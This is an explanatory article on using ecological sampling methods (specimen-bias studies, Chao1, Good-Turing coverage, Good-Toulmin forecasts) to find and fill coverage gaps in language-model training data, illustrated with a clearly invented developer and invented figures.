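# Finding and filling gaps in AI training data with methods from ecological sampling

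## Biased collections in museums and in training data

Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, learn to produce text from a very large set of examples called training data. What a model does well depends a good deal on these examples, and developers collect most of them from sources that are easy to reach. As a result, the data contain more English than Swahili, more public web pages than private ones, and more common requests than rare ones. Where there are few examples, a model may still perform adequately, or it may answer badly or act in ways its developer didn't intend. Developers often discover these failures only when a user complains.

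Ecologists have worked with biased data for much longer than AI developers have. Collectors have been filling museums with plants and animals for some three hundred years, and volunteers with phones have recently recorded billions of sightings. Nobody planned either collection as a representative sample of nature. To learn from them where a species lives or how many species a forest holds, ecologists have to work out what the collections miss, and they have developed statistical methods for doing so. Some of these methods can help AI developers find what their training data underrepresents and decide what to collect next.

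### How specimens and sightings come about

A voucher specimen is a preserved plant or animal in a museum or herbarium (a library of pressed plants), where researchers can re-examine it. An observation is a reported sighting without a specimen. Many observations now come from volunteers using apps such as iNaturalist, which collects photographs of any wild organism, and eBird, which collects lists of birds. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database, combines both kinds of record. It held 3.13 billion records in July 2025, according to *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data* (Hughes, Demirel and colleagues).

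Biological collections contain more specimens from places that are easy to reach. In *Bias assessments to expand research harnessing biological collections*, Meineke and Daru (2021) describe specimens clustering around roads, airports, cities, harbours and field stations, with few from deserts, mountain tops and thick rainforest. Permission also affects where biologists collect. In *Debiasing Collection in Field Biology*, Halm and Santana (2025) point out that biologists tend to return to the same sites every year and avoid private, Indigenous and military land. Getting permission to work on private land sometimes takes longer than the study.

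Collectors also tend to avoid spiny plants and leaves too big for a standard herbarium sheet. They prefer plants in full flower, so herbarium specimens indicate peak flowering fairly well but the start of flowering poorly. Attractive species are better represented than dull ones. For example, GBIF has records for 96.7% of butterfly species but only 45.4% of bee species and 42.9% of hoverfly species, according to *Investigating the Spatial Biases and Temporal Trends in Insect Pollinator Occurrence Data*.

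*Two decades of Landsat images reveal spatial and temporal dynamics of invasion* offers rare direct evidence of how much of the roadside pattern comes from people and how much from nature. It maps one invasive weed, leafy spurge, using both volunteers' records and plants that a computer model picked out in satellite images. Half of the volunteers' records lay within 1 km of a road, while half of the satellite detections lay within 3 km. The satellite detections were still closer to roads than chance would put them, so the weed probably does favour roadsides and the volunteers exaggerate a real pattern. Removing the whole roadside effect from the records would therefore remove some of that real pattern too.

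Species records cover the planet very unevenly. *SAGE* (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that map species, cites a 2021 estimate that less than 7% of the Earth's 5 km grid squares had any record. Hughes and colleagues give a newer, higher figure of 15.52% in 2025, up from 6.19% in 2015. Much of the growth was in richer countries. South Korea went from 26% to almost complete coverage, while Libya remains below 5%. Of the squares that have data, 28% hold a single record. Some of the new coverage is also limited to one species. In the Southern Ocean, much of it comes from elephant seals wearing trackers, which add almost nothing about any other animal.

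Using a finer grid, with squares of about 1 km, El-Gabbas (2026), in *A Global, Taxon-Stratified, High-Resolution Sampling-Effort Dataset*, found 95% of records on 0.33% of the Earth's surface and none on about 98% of it. Birds make up roughly 77% of the records. Across twenty classes of land animals and plants, García-Roselló, González-Dacosta and Lobo (2023), in *The biased distribution of existing information on biodiversity*, found no correlation between the number of species in a class and the number of records per species. The squares they judged well surveyed covered barely 1% of the world's variety of climates.

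Adding more records does not necessarily correct these biases. Daru and Rodriguez (2023), in *Mass production of unvouchered records fails to represent global biodiversity patterns*, analyzed about 1.9 billion GBIF records of plants, butterflies, amphibians, birds, reptiles and mammals. They counted the species documented by specimens and by observations in each family and each grid square, then compared both counts with those expected from experts' range maps. Observations vastly outnumber specimens, but they matched the expected pattern less well for most groups, with birds the exception. Observations also left longer gaps in time. For a typical plant species, the average month since 1950 is 4.7 years from the nearest specimen and 8.6 years from the nearest observation.

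The result is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Experts draw range maps partly from the same records, a circularity that Daru and Rodriguez acknowledge. For amphibians, reptiles and mammals, the specimens were also the more geographically clustered of the two kinds of record. Daru and Rodriguez suggest that amateurs keep to trails and parks near home while professionals go to remote areas, but that does not hold everywhere. *Documenting biodiversity with digital data* compares three areas, and in two of them the herbarium specimens came from closer to roads than the iNaturalist records did. It is therefore hard to say in general which sort of collector is more biased. It does seem safe to say that gathering more records in the same way mostly adds records from places that already had them.

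### How a language model's data comes about

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next fragment of a huge quantity of text from what came before. Post-training uses far fewer examples and shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, when it refuses, and how it uses software tools.

Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and most developers take at least some of it from Common Crawl, an archive maintained by a non-profit of the same name. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the archive as monthly partial samples of the sites that a crawler can reach from a starting list of addresses, which the non-profit first crowdsourced in 2008. The archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).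 Nearly half of a month's pages are usually in English. The crawler skips pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media.

Crawlers depend on links as collectors depend on roads, so a page that nothing links to is hard to reach, however good it is. Later steps can only remove pages, so they cannot recover what the crawler missed. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, makes this point about the many open training sets that start from Common Crawl and compete on how well they filter it.

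Filtering then biases the collection further. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents this process for the open model of that name. Simple rules discard documents that are very short, very long, highly repetitive or low in letters and digits, and together such rules remove 76% of the pool. A classifier then keeps only text it identifies as English. Other developers use a model to assess quality. CCNet, an early filtered version of Common Crawl, scored pages with small language models trained on Wikipedia, and a filter of this kind favours text that resembles its training data. DCLM, another well-known training set, uses a classifier chosen because the resulting models scored higher on general tests. This is a reasonable criterion, but like the botanist's preference for plants in flower, it selects what suits the collector's intended use.

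By its own account, Common Crawl started a Web Languages Project in December 2024 to correct its balance of languages. The project asks speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An ecologist would call this a targeted survey, meaning new collection in places chosen because existing records are weak there. However, the speakers of Wolof or Zhuang who use GitHub may not be typical of all speakers of those languages.

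Developers get post-training data from several sources. They hire people to write sample conversations and to judge which of two answers is better, reuse logs of requests that people have sent to their products, and have models write examples, called synthetic data. Each source has its own sampling bias, like the bias toward roadsides in museum collections. Skilled writers are easier to hire in some languages than in others. A program can check whether code runs more easily than whether advice to a grieving person was kind, so easily checked tasks tend to be overrepresented. Logs come only from people who already use the product. If an assistant is poor at Bengali, Bengali speakers stop using it, few Bengali requests reach the logs, and the language then looks unimportant to anyone reading them. Model-written examples tend to repeat patterns in the writing of the model that produced them.

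Post-training sets are also small enough for a developer to choose their contents more or less deliberately, which nobody can do with billions of web pages. Ecological methods therefore have the most to offer in post-training, although they apply to pretraining too.

### A common vocabulary

The following example illustrates the terms with an invented developer and invented numbers. The developer's assistant works in six languages, both in plain chat and in a setting where it can use software tools, for instance to order goods or issue refunds.

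The *target distribution* is the range of inputs and situations that a model is meant to handle, with the weight each should carry. A dataset is biased only relative to a target distribution. Halm and Santana similarly argue that a skewed museum collection is a problem only if the skew defeats the collection's purpose. They borrow an example from pollution research, in which a householder who suspects a leaking oil tank takes soil from around the tank rather than from random spots across the yard. Likewise, having little poetry in the training data is not a problem for a coding tool.

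A *cell* is one division of the target distribution, such as one topic in one language and one setting. With 40 topics, six languages and two settings, the invented developer has 480 cells. Its 48,000 post-training examples average 100 per cell, but English chat about billing has 3,000, while Swahili questions about medicines with the ordering tool switched on have four. A *coverage gap* is a cell with too few or too poor examples for the model to behave there as intended. Having only four examples makes a gap likely but not certain, because the definition depends on how the model behaves.

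*Effort* is how much looking or collecting people did in a cell, whatever they found. Suppose the developer's reviewers read 2,000 English conversations about medicines and find ten in which the assistant ordered a drug without asking about allergies. They read 20 such conversations in Swahili and find none. At the English rate, 20 conversations would contain a tenth of a case on average, so finding none is almost no evidence that the problem is rarer in Swahili. Ecologists also separate effort from findings. Arens and colleagues give each species one score for how thoroughly people have sampled its range and another for how often it turns up in the places they sampled.

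Records differ in how much they show about the effort behind them. An iNaturalist photograph shows that somebody saw a bird, whereas an eBird checklist gives every species the observer noticed in one outing, so a missing name is some evidence that the species was absent. Beery, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners*, call the first kind presence-only data and the second presence-absence data. A file of bad answers that users happened to report is presence-only. A log of every conversation that reviewers read, including the unremarkable ones, is much closer to a checklist and takes little more work to keep.

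A *probe* is one test input that a developer gives a model to see whether a behaviour appears. *Detection probability* is the chance that one probe, or one visit by an ecologist, reveals something that is there. If the assistant skips the allergy question in one conversation out of ten, five independent probes will all miss the fault 59% of the time. To account for these misses, ecologists use occupancy models, which estimate from repeated visits how many sites hold a species that some visits failed to find.

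| In ecology | In training data | For the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Cell | Medicines, in Swahili, with the ordering tool |
| Species | Kind of request, or behaviour of the model | A request to change a prescription; ordering without asking about allergies |
| Survey visit | Probe | One test request to the assistant |
| Collector's effort | Reviewing or collecting effort | Conversations that Swahili-speaking reviewers read or write |

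The species row has two entries because developers look for different things in their data and in the finished model. They count the kinds of request in the data, much as an entomologist sorts the contents of a trap. They test the model for a behaviour, which may be one they hope not to find.

### Where the comparison gives way

To fill a gap in a species map, an ecologist has to send someone to look, and if the species isn't there, the gap remains. A developer can fill a gap in training data by writing the missing examples or having a model write them. Ecologists' advice on finding gaps should therefore carry over to training data better than their advice on filling them. But invented examples may not match real use. Swahili conversations written in an office in California, for example, reflect what the writers imagine Swahili speakers ask.

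A model also generalises from one cell to another. Training on refund requests in Spanish will usually improve refunds in Portuguese, so a model may perform well in a cell with no examples. Examples from other cells can also improve performance in a weak one, which became a practical matter when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced misbehaviour to a gap in its safety training. Ecologists similarly predict whether a species lives at one lake from records at similar lakes. But those records change only the ecologist's estimate, whereas new training examples change the model itself, including in cells that nobody meant to affect.

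The last difference is that the developer invents the cells. Ecologists also choose their grids, and the choice greatly affects the result. El-Gabbas finds that about 98% of the Earth's surface has no records when divided into 1 km squares, and 67% when divided into 20 km squares. But both grids cover the same physical surface, which anyone can visit, whereas a cell such as "medicines, in Swahili, with the ordering tool" doesn't correspond to a physical place. A developer who divides topics differently gets a different set of gaps, and a kind of request that nobody thought of has no cell, so it can't be counted as a gap. Even the web, which exists independently of any developer, has no full list of its contents. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) states that it "is not an enumerable population at any point in time" and uses Common Crawl as the best available stand-in. Any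 method that assumes a fixed list of sites therefore needs the developer to write the list first.

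## Stating what the data should cover and dividing it into cells

A developer has to write down what its data is for before it can look for gaps, because one collection can be short of different things for different purposes. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of web pages into 24 topics, trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of those topics, and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests of a finished model. For MMLU, which consists of exam questions, the predicted mixture had far more science and technology than the corpus did, and more history and health. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it had more about home, hobbies and fashion.

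A useful statement of the target gives the weights and names what is out of scope. The hypothetical developer bases its weights on the customers it expects to serve, not on its product's logs, which would give Bengali almost no weight. It raises the weights where a mistake would cost someone money or harm them. If it decides not to offer refunds in Swahili, the lack of Swahili refund examples is no longer a gap, but the assistant still needs examples of telling a Swahili speaker that it can't issue a refund.

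### Written taxonomies and clusters

The developer then divides the target into cells, and the division determines which gaps it can find. The most direct way is to write a taxonomy. Wettig and colleagues reviewed existing web directories, drafted categories, had a large language model sort sample pages into them, and revised the categories where its labels were uncertain. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model couldn't reliably distinguish them. They ended with 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, news and academic writing, and trained small classifiers to label the whole corpus.

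Merging topics can hide gaps. Mathematics was merged into "Science & Technology", so a corpus with many gadget reviews and almost no mathematics would seem to cover the merged topic well. *Olmo 3* describes a grid that splits each of the same 24 topics into 20 levels of text quality, giving 480 subsets. The grid isn't divided by format, so its counts wouldn't show a shortage of tutorials.

The main alternative is to let an algorithm form the groups. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups documents whose numbers are close. Wettig and colleagues compared 24 such clusters with their own topic and format categories, using a score that is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The clusters scored 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format, and using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more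 than 0.03. A developer relying on clusters would probably notice a missing topic but could easily overlook a missing format.

For choosing a training mixture, the clusters did almost as well as the written categories. Models trained on the original mixture averaged 51.6% across nine tests, compared with 53.2% for clusters, 53.7% for topics and 54.6% for topics and formats combined. Clusters are less useful for finding gaps, because the algorithm can only group documents that exist. If the data contains no Swahili refund requests, no cluster will represent them, but a written taxonomy can include an empty cell for them. Clusters can still reveal kinds of document that the taxonomy's writers forgot, though estimating how many kinds are missing from both requires other methods.

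*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that divided the same 115,839 documents by source, by meaning, and by the change each document would make to a model's parameters during training. The groupings differed substantially. Those based on meaning and on parameter changes agreed least, and the pattern was the same with 7, 25 or 100 groups. A developer who wants to be confident that a gap is real could therefore check whether it appears under two divisions.

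### Dividing the map or the climate

Ecologists also choose between two ways of dividing a survey area. They can divide it by location, so that they visit every region, or by environmental conditions such as temperature and rainfall, so that they visit every climate. Nuñez-Penichet, Cobos and colleagues (2022), in *Selection of sampling sites for biodiversity inventory*, compared the two approaches and released their methods as a software package called biosurvey.

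They began by reducing a set of climate measurements to two axes with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements along which places differ most. The two axes kept 74% of the variation in Mexico and 94% in Rwanda. They then laid a 25-by-25 grid over the axes. Only 311 of the 625 blocks matched any place in Mexico, and only 160 matched any place in Rwanda. The empty blocks aren't gaps, because many combinations of heat and rain don't occur in those countries. A developer's grid will also contain combinations that no user is likely to produce, and the developer should mark them as outside the target instead of paying someone to fill them.

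For Mexico, the team picked 30 survey sites by each of four methods. They chose sites at random, spaced them evenly across the map, or spaced them evenly across the climate grid. The fourth method also used the climate grid, but included a second site wherever one climate occurred in two separate areas. They then used expert-checked range maps to count the bird, amphibian and reptile species that each set of sites would have found. The two methods that used climate did best. The other two did worse because they repeatedly put sites in the most common climates, with random selection generally doing worst and even spacing across the map slightly better.

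This is decent evidence for dividing by conditions, but it comes from one country. The test may also have favoured the climate methods, because the range maps were derived from species distribution models, which predict where a species occurs from records and environmental measurements. Nuñez-Penichet and colleagues expect geography to matter more in places like the Philippines, where physical barriers separate species.

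In training data, an example's source (a website, a contractor or a product log) is like its place on the map, and its topic, language and setting are like the climate. Taking equal amounts from every source would still yield mostly common requests, since most sources contain more of them. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, likewise describes division by source as easy but often too coarse, and reports better results from finer divisions by meaning. The idea of a second site also applies to training data. Spanish refund requests from Spain and Mexico belong to one cell, but the vocabulary and consumer law differ, so the developer would want some of each.

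### How large a cell should be

The right dimensions depend on how broad a range the developer wants the data to cover. Nuñez-Penichet and colleagues point out that climate may hardly vary within a single river basin, and suggest vegetation or soil as better dimensions there. Similarly, a developer whose assistant only handles billing would learn little from dividing its data by broad topic, and might instead divide it by whether the customer is angry or whether the account records contradict the customer's claims.

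Large cells hide gaps, but small ones contain too few examples to judge. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) used the 576 combinations of topic and format from *Organize the Web* as cells. The 288 largest held 94% of a corpus of 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they dropped the rest. This suited their aim of estimating how much each cell contributes to a model's test scores, but a developer looking for gaps would most need to examine the cells they dropped.

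Experiments on training mixtures have not established a best number of cells. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), models got better at predicting held-out text as the number of clusters rose from 7 to 11, and worse beyond that. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that fine divisions produce many small categories whose effects are hard to estimate. Yet Baniecki and colleagues got good results with 288 cells by choosing their trial mixtures more carefully, so the number of cells that works depends partly on the method. All of this work is aimed at finding the division that produces the best mixture, which may not be the best division for finding missing data.

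A developer can also let cell size vary. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges test questions in a tree that runs from broad abilities to narrow ones. A language model labels the ability each question requires, and an algorithm repeatedly divides the labels into smaller clusters. Starting at the top, the method checks whether the tested model's accuracy on a branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports the branch as a weakness only if all of its sub-branches with enough questions are weak too. Otherwise it looks further down, stopping where there are too few questions to judge. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships, a difference that its overall score did not show.

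Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests they run, and leave users to adjust the threshold. The correction matters on a large grid because, at the usual 5% significance level, about 12 of 240 sound cells would look weak by chance.

The invented developer started with a grid of 480 cells, but reviewing 50 examples in each would mean reading 24,000 conversations, which is more than it can manage. It merges its 40 topics into 12 and postpones its sixth language, leaving English, Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali and Swahili. But it divides software tool use more finely than before, because looking up an order and refunding money go wrong in different ways. It now has four settings: plain chat, tools that only look things up, tools that act (placing an order or issuing a refund), and long tasks that the assistant does unattended. Twelve topics, five languages and four settings make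 240 cells, or 12,000 conversations to review. The developer keeps the 40 old topics as labels so that it can still examine a cell in more detail if it seems suspicious.

### Subgoals drawn from a purpose

Microsoft's GoalCover derives the cells from the purpose itself. It is designed for fine-tuning data, the examples with which a developer adapts an existing model to a task, and Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, describe how it works:

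1. **Goal.** The user states a goal, such as a medical question-answering system for clinical decisions. A language model asks about whatever the goal leaves open, for instance which specialties to cover and what warnings to give about drug interactions.
2. **Subgoals.** The model turns the answers into a list of subgoals. Together they should cover the whole goal, no two should overlap, and each should be a single ability that someone could test separately.
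3. **Scoring.** A model scores every example against every subgoal on a six-step scale, from 0 for irrelevant or counterproductive to 1 for a direct demonstration of the ability, and gives a reason. A subgoal's score is the average over all examples.
4. **Gap report.** For each subgoal that scores below a threshold, a model reads the reasons behind the low scores, summarises what is missing and recommends what to add. GoalCover can also write synthetic examples to fill the gap.

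To test the scoring, the team removed examples from three datasets of legal summaries, programming tasks and medical questions. They deleted every example containing certain words, such as "cardiac" and "ECG" for cardiology, and scored the rest again. They report that scores for the targeted subgoals fell by 25.6% on average and the others by 2.1%, but the six targeted drops they list average about 32% and range from 9% to 91%. The targeted subgoal fell furthest in every case.

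The test is fairly easy, since deleting the examples that mention hearts should lower a score for cardiology. The scores also have a weakness because each is an average over the whole dataset, so it reflects the share of relevant examples and not their number. When the team removed bills that mentioned money, the score for healthcare terminology rose by 21%, although nobody had added a healthcare bill. A developer with 300 excellent examples of a rare ability could lower the score for that ability by adding thousands of good examples of something else. The developer should therefore count the high-scoring examples for each subgoal as well as averaging the scores.

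The medical scores were low even before any removal, at 0.222 for clinical reasoning and 0.068 for cardiology. The dataset consists of biomedical research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, and it is a poor match for the goal of advising clinicians.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also trained a model with 14 billion parameters to summarise financial reports, and had another model grade the summaries out of 5. Training on 9,216 unfiltered examples gave a score of 3.77. Keeping only the 4,375 examples that best matched the subgoals raised it to 4.12, and adding 2,209 synthetic examples raised it to 4.20. Training on synthetic examples alone gave 4.02.

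Filtering clearly helped, but it did so by removing irrelevant examples rather than by filling a gap. The further gain from synthetic examples is less certain. When the team scored ten kinds of report separately, adding synthetic examples improved on the filtered data for one kind, made no difference for three and lowered the score for six. The experiment used one model and one training method.

Scoring every example against every subgoal also takes more model calls as the list of subgoals grows. With 240 subgoals and 43,200 examples, the invented developer would need more than ten million calls. Sorting each example into one cell, then doing the detailed scoring only for cells that seem to have few examples, would take far fewer.

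### Slices by language

A developer who serves several languages needs to examine each one separately, because a multilingual dataset can be good in one language and poor in another. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French that are used to teach models to handle harmful content or to test how they handle it. They treated each language within a resource as a separate slice, which gave seven slices for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. For each of the 25 slices they filled in 31 fields, checking the claims in the resource's paper against the paper's tables and the released files, and then rated six kinds of gap from none to severe.

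| Kind of gap | What the auditors looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Translated text that passes for native writing | Hausa prompts that began as English and went through machine translation before native speakers edited them |
| Annotation | No measure of how far annotators agreed in that language | Only 6 of the 25 slices had one |
| Access | Data that developers can't obtain as described | A Hausa release with 300 items, where the paper describes 986 |
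| Harm categories | Kinds of harm with no examples | No Hausa examples about self-harm |
| Reuse | The same text in several datasets | Four Swahili datasets that share a pool of tweets |
| Measured quality | A study's own figures showing that one language came out worse | Hausa policy texts that scored 66 for translation quality, below the study's own minimum of 70, while the Swahili ones scored 93 |

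Onuoha and colleagues also sorted the content into six categories of harm and checked which had native examples, meaning text originally written in the language. Hausa had them only for hate speech and harassment. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any for self-harm or sexual content, where people often use euphemisms that a translated English sentence won't contain. French had none for extremism or misinformation. Swahili had native misinformation examples because researchers had collected tweets about an election. The gaps therefore don't simply follow the amount of text available in each language.

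Swahili had the most slices, but much of that came from reuse, so counting datasets would have given the wrong answer about which language had the best coverage. Even a single language can be too large a cell. For example, none of the Hausa slices included text in Ajami, the Arabic-derived script that some Hausa writers use.

One person rated each slice in the audit, nobody independently repeated the ratings, and the search for datasets was not exhaustive. The audit covers only published data, and companies may hold more. The auditors link scarce data to reports that some attempts to misuse models still succeed in these languages, but acknowledge that an audit can't establish the cause.

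The invented developer should therefore record more than a count in each cell. Suppose that 1,900 of its 2,280 Swahili chat examples are machine translations from English. The count would look adequate, and the developer would see the gap only if it had recorded where the examples came from.

### Healthy averages over empty cells

Postponing the sixth language leaves the developer with 43,200 examples, an average of 180 per cell. Each entry in the table is the total for all 12 topics, and all the figures are invented.

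| | Plain chat | Look-up tools | Tools that act | Unattended tasks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 12,000 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,800 | 24,000 |
| Spanish | 5,400 | 1,680 | 960 | 360 | 8,400 |
| Portuguese | 3,900 | 900 | 480 | 120 | 5,400 |
| Bengali | 2,700 | 240 | 60 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Swahili | 2,280 | 108 | 12 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Total | 26,280 | 8,928 | 5,712 | 2,280 | 43,200 |

Every language has at least 2,400 examples and every setting at least 2,280. But there are no Bengali or Swahili examples of unattended tasks, which leaves 24 cells empty. Swahili has only 12 examples of tools that act. Four of them are about medicines, and the remaining eight can cover at most eight of the other 11 topics, so at least three more cells are empty. In total, at least 27 of the 240 cells are empty.

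An average test score would also hide the problem. If the test has the same mix of requests as the developer's examples, Swahili requests with tools that act make up about 0.03% of it, so the assistant could fail all of them and lose only about 0.03 points out of 100.

Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, found the same pattern in collections of images. For each class of image, such as a bird species, they measured how often each labelled feature appeared. In a collection of bird photographs, 67.2% of the species-feature pairs had coverage below 5%, and 53.9% had no examples. The share below 5% was 26.9% for photographs of faces and 33.9% for skin lesions. Many of the bird pairs are presumably empty because the species lacks the feature, just as Mexico lacks some climates. But when the team deliberately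 reduced the examples of a pair, the model's representation of it got worse, so shortages that aren't natural matter.

Rare situations often consist of common parts. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From Modalities to Propositions*, had a model describe driving videos in simple statements such as "pedestrian crossing street" and "road is wet". Each is common, but their combination with a red light is much rarer, and a developer can search for it without having planned a cell for it. Comparing the labels of training and test clips also revealed a difference that a count of crosswalk clips would have missed. At crosswalks, the car mostly stopped and waited in the training clips but continued driving in many of the test clips.

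## Estimating how much a sample has missed

The invented developer found its 27 empty cells by reading a table, because it had listed all 240 cells beforehand. It can't list in advance every request that people might make within a cell. Someone asking about medicines may want to know whether they can halve a tablet, which pharmacy has it in stock, or what to do with an old packet. Kinds of failure are also open-ended, so the developer has to estimate how many types of request and failure it is missing. Ecologists have to do the same for insects in a rainforest, where nobody has a full list of the species.

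Suppose the developer draws 1,000 requests at random from last month's log, and its reviewers sort them by type. They find 310 types, of which 60 appear once and 20 appear twice. Ecologists call types that appear once singletons and types that appear twice doubletons, and they write the number of each as f₁ and f₂.

### The unseen share of requests

An obvious way to estimate a type's share of all requests is to take its share of the sample. But these shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the types that the sample missed. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a better method while breaking codes in the Second World War. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, retell Good's later explanation of it. Imagine that the developer draws one more request. If its type is new, it will be a singleton in the enlarged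 sample. The requests came in no particular order, so the last one is as likely to be a singleton as any other. The chance that the next request is of a new type is therefore about the share of singletons among the requests:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of requests in the sample. The developer can reach the same estimate by setting aside each request in turn and checking whether the other 999 include its type. For 60 requests they don't, so the unseen share is about 60 / 1,000, or 6%. The remaining 94% is the sample coverage, the share of all requests whose types the reviewers have already seen.

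Lee and Böhme (2024) prove in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the expected unseen share depends almost entirely on how often the seen types appear, so the calculation doesn't require a guess at the total number of types. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the error. With 1,000 requests, the true share could reasonably be between 4% and 8%.

The 6% applies only to last month's log, because that is what the developer sampled. Bengali speakers who had already given up on the assistant made no requests that month, so the estimate leaves out whatever they would have asked.

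### A minimum number of unseen types

The unseen 6% could consist of a few types or a great many. Anne Chao, a statistician, worked out a minimum for the number of types, known as Chao1:

number of types ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of types in the sample. For the developer, the formula gives 310 + 3,600 / 40, or 400, so at least 90 types are missing from the sample.

The formula is exact if all the rare types are equally rare. Suppose each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, then gives the numbers of types that appear zero, one and two times in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so there are λ/2 times as many doubletons as singletons. The developer's sample has a third as many, so λ is 2/3, and the number of unseen types is 60 divided by 2/3, which is 90. Real types aren't equally rare, and the ones a sample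 misses tend to be rarer than the ones it catches. It takes more of them to make up the same share of requests, so 90 is a minimum. If a sample has no doubletons, ecologists replace the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2.

No formula can give the maximum number of missed types from the sample alone. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out that many different communities are consistent with the same sample. If another 5,000 types of request each accounted for one request in ten million, the developer's sample would probably look the same.

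The minimum can also be far below the true number. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers had six meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. To test the formulas, they assumed that the model could have given 21 further meanings, each with a 1% chance. The three singletons put the unseen share at 3 / 15, or 20%, very close to the assumed 21%. But the Chao1 formula gives a minimum of only 2.25 unseen meanings, which is correct but not very informative when the assumed number is 21.

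Estimates from such small samples are also unstable. With two singletons instead of three, the estimated share would have been 13%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate toward 50% when singletons make up much of the sample, and they report that it gives steadier results for small samples with many rare types.

### Comparing samples at equal coverage

Developers will want to know whether users of one language ask for a wider range of things than users of another. Comparing the number of request types in each sample can give the wrong answer, because a larger sample usually contains more types. Cutting the larger sample to the size of the smaller one doesn't fully solve the problem, since a sample of a given size captures more of the range in a group whose requests are less varied. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) compares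 samples at equal coverage instead.

One example compares beetles from two sites at Osa, one with old forest and the other with regrown forest. The regrown site's sample had more species, with 140 among 976 beetles against 112 among 237 at the old site, but it was also more complete. Its 70 singletons put its coverage at 93%, while the old site's 84 singletons put its coverage at only 65%. Thinning the regrown sample to 65% coverage would leave roughly 55 beetles from about 30 species, compared with 112 species in the old forest's sample. Chao1 also ranks the old forest higher, with at least 463 species against at least 284.

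The developer might similarly have 200 Bengali requests of 90 types, 50 of them singletons. Coverage is 75%, compared with 94% for the full log, so the 90 types don't show that Bengali speakers ask for fewer kinds of thing. The developer can thin the larger sample to 75% coverage, or read more Bengali requests until their coverage also reaches 94%. Chao and Jost suggest the second approach, sampling each site until it reaches a target coverage, because this avoids collecting extra data or throwing any away. Once the sample reaches the target, the developer can stop reading the log, but only tests of the model can show whether the assistant handles these requests well.

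### Forecasting what more collecting would find

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. Fisher gave an answer, and Good and a colleague, G. H. Toulmin, later improved on it. If the new sample is t times the size of the old one, their forecast is:

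new types ≈ f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

The formula follows from the Poisson distribution. A type that averages λ appearances per sample has a chance of e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)) of being absent from the first sample and present in the second. Expanding the second factor in powers of t gives terms that match the chances of the type appearing once, twice, three times and so on in the first sample. Adding these up over all types gives the expected values of f₁, f₂, f₃, …, which the developer can replace with the observed counts. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) includes Corbet's table, which has 118 species trapped once, 74 twice and 44 three times. For a second trip as long as the first, t is 1, and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

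The forecast is reliable only up to about that point. When t is above 1, each term is multiplied by a larger power of t than the last, and the sum swings wildly. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proves that, up to a doubling of the sample, no method can have a worst-case mean squared error less than half that of Good and Toulmin's. Eriksson calls the formula "dreadful" beyond a doubling. Orlitsky and colleagues extend its range by giving less weight to the later terms. They also prove that no method can reliably forecast much beyond a certain multiple of the original sample, and that this multiple grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size. Chiu and Chao advise against forecasting the number of species beyond two or three times the sample.

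For the developer's next 100 requests, t is 0.1 and the formula gives 6 − 0.2 plus a small remainder, or about six new types. Two other methods can forecast further ahead. One assumes that there are exactly 90 unseen types and that each receives one request in 1,500. The other, which Eriksson recommends for distant forecasts, assumes that the number of rare types follows a power law, so each lower level of frequency always has many more types. Its forecast is S(1 + t)^(f₁/S) − S new types.

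| Further requests | New types, if only 90 are unseen | New types, under a power law |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 183 |

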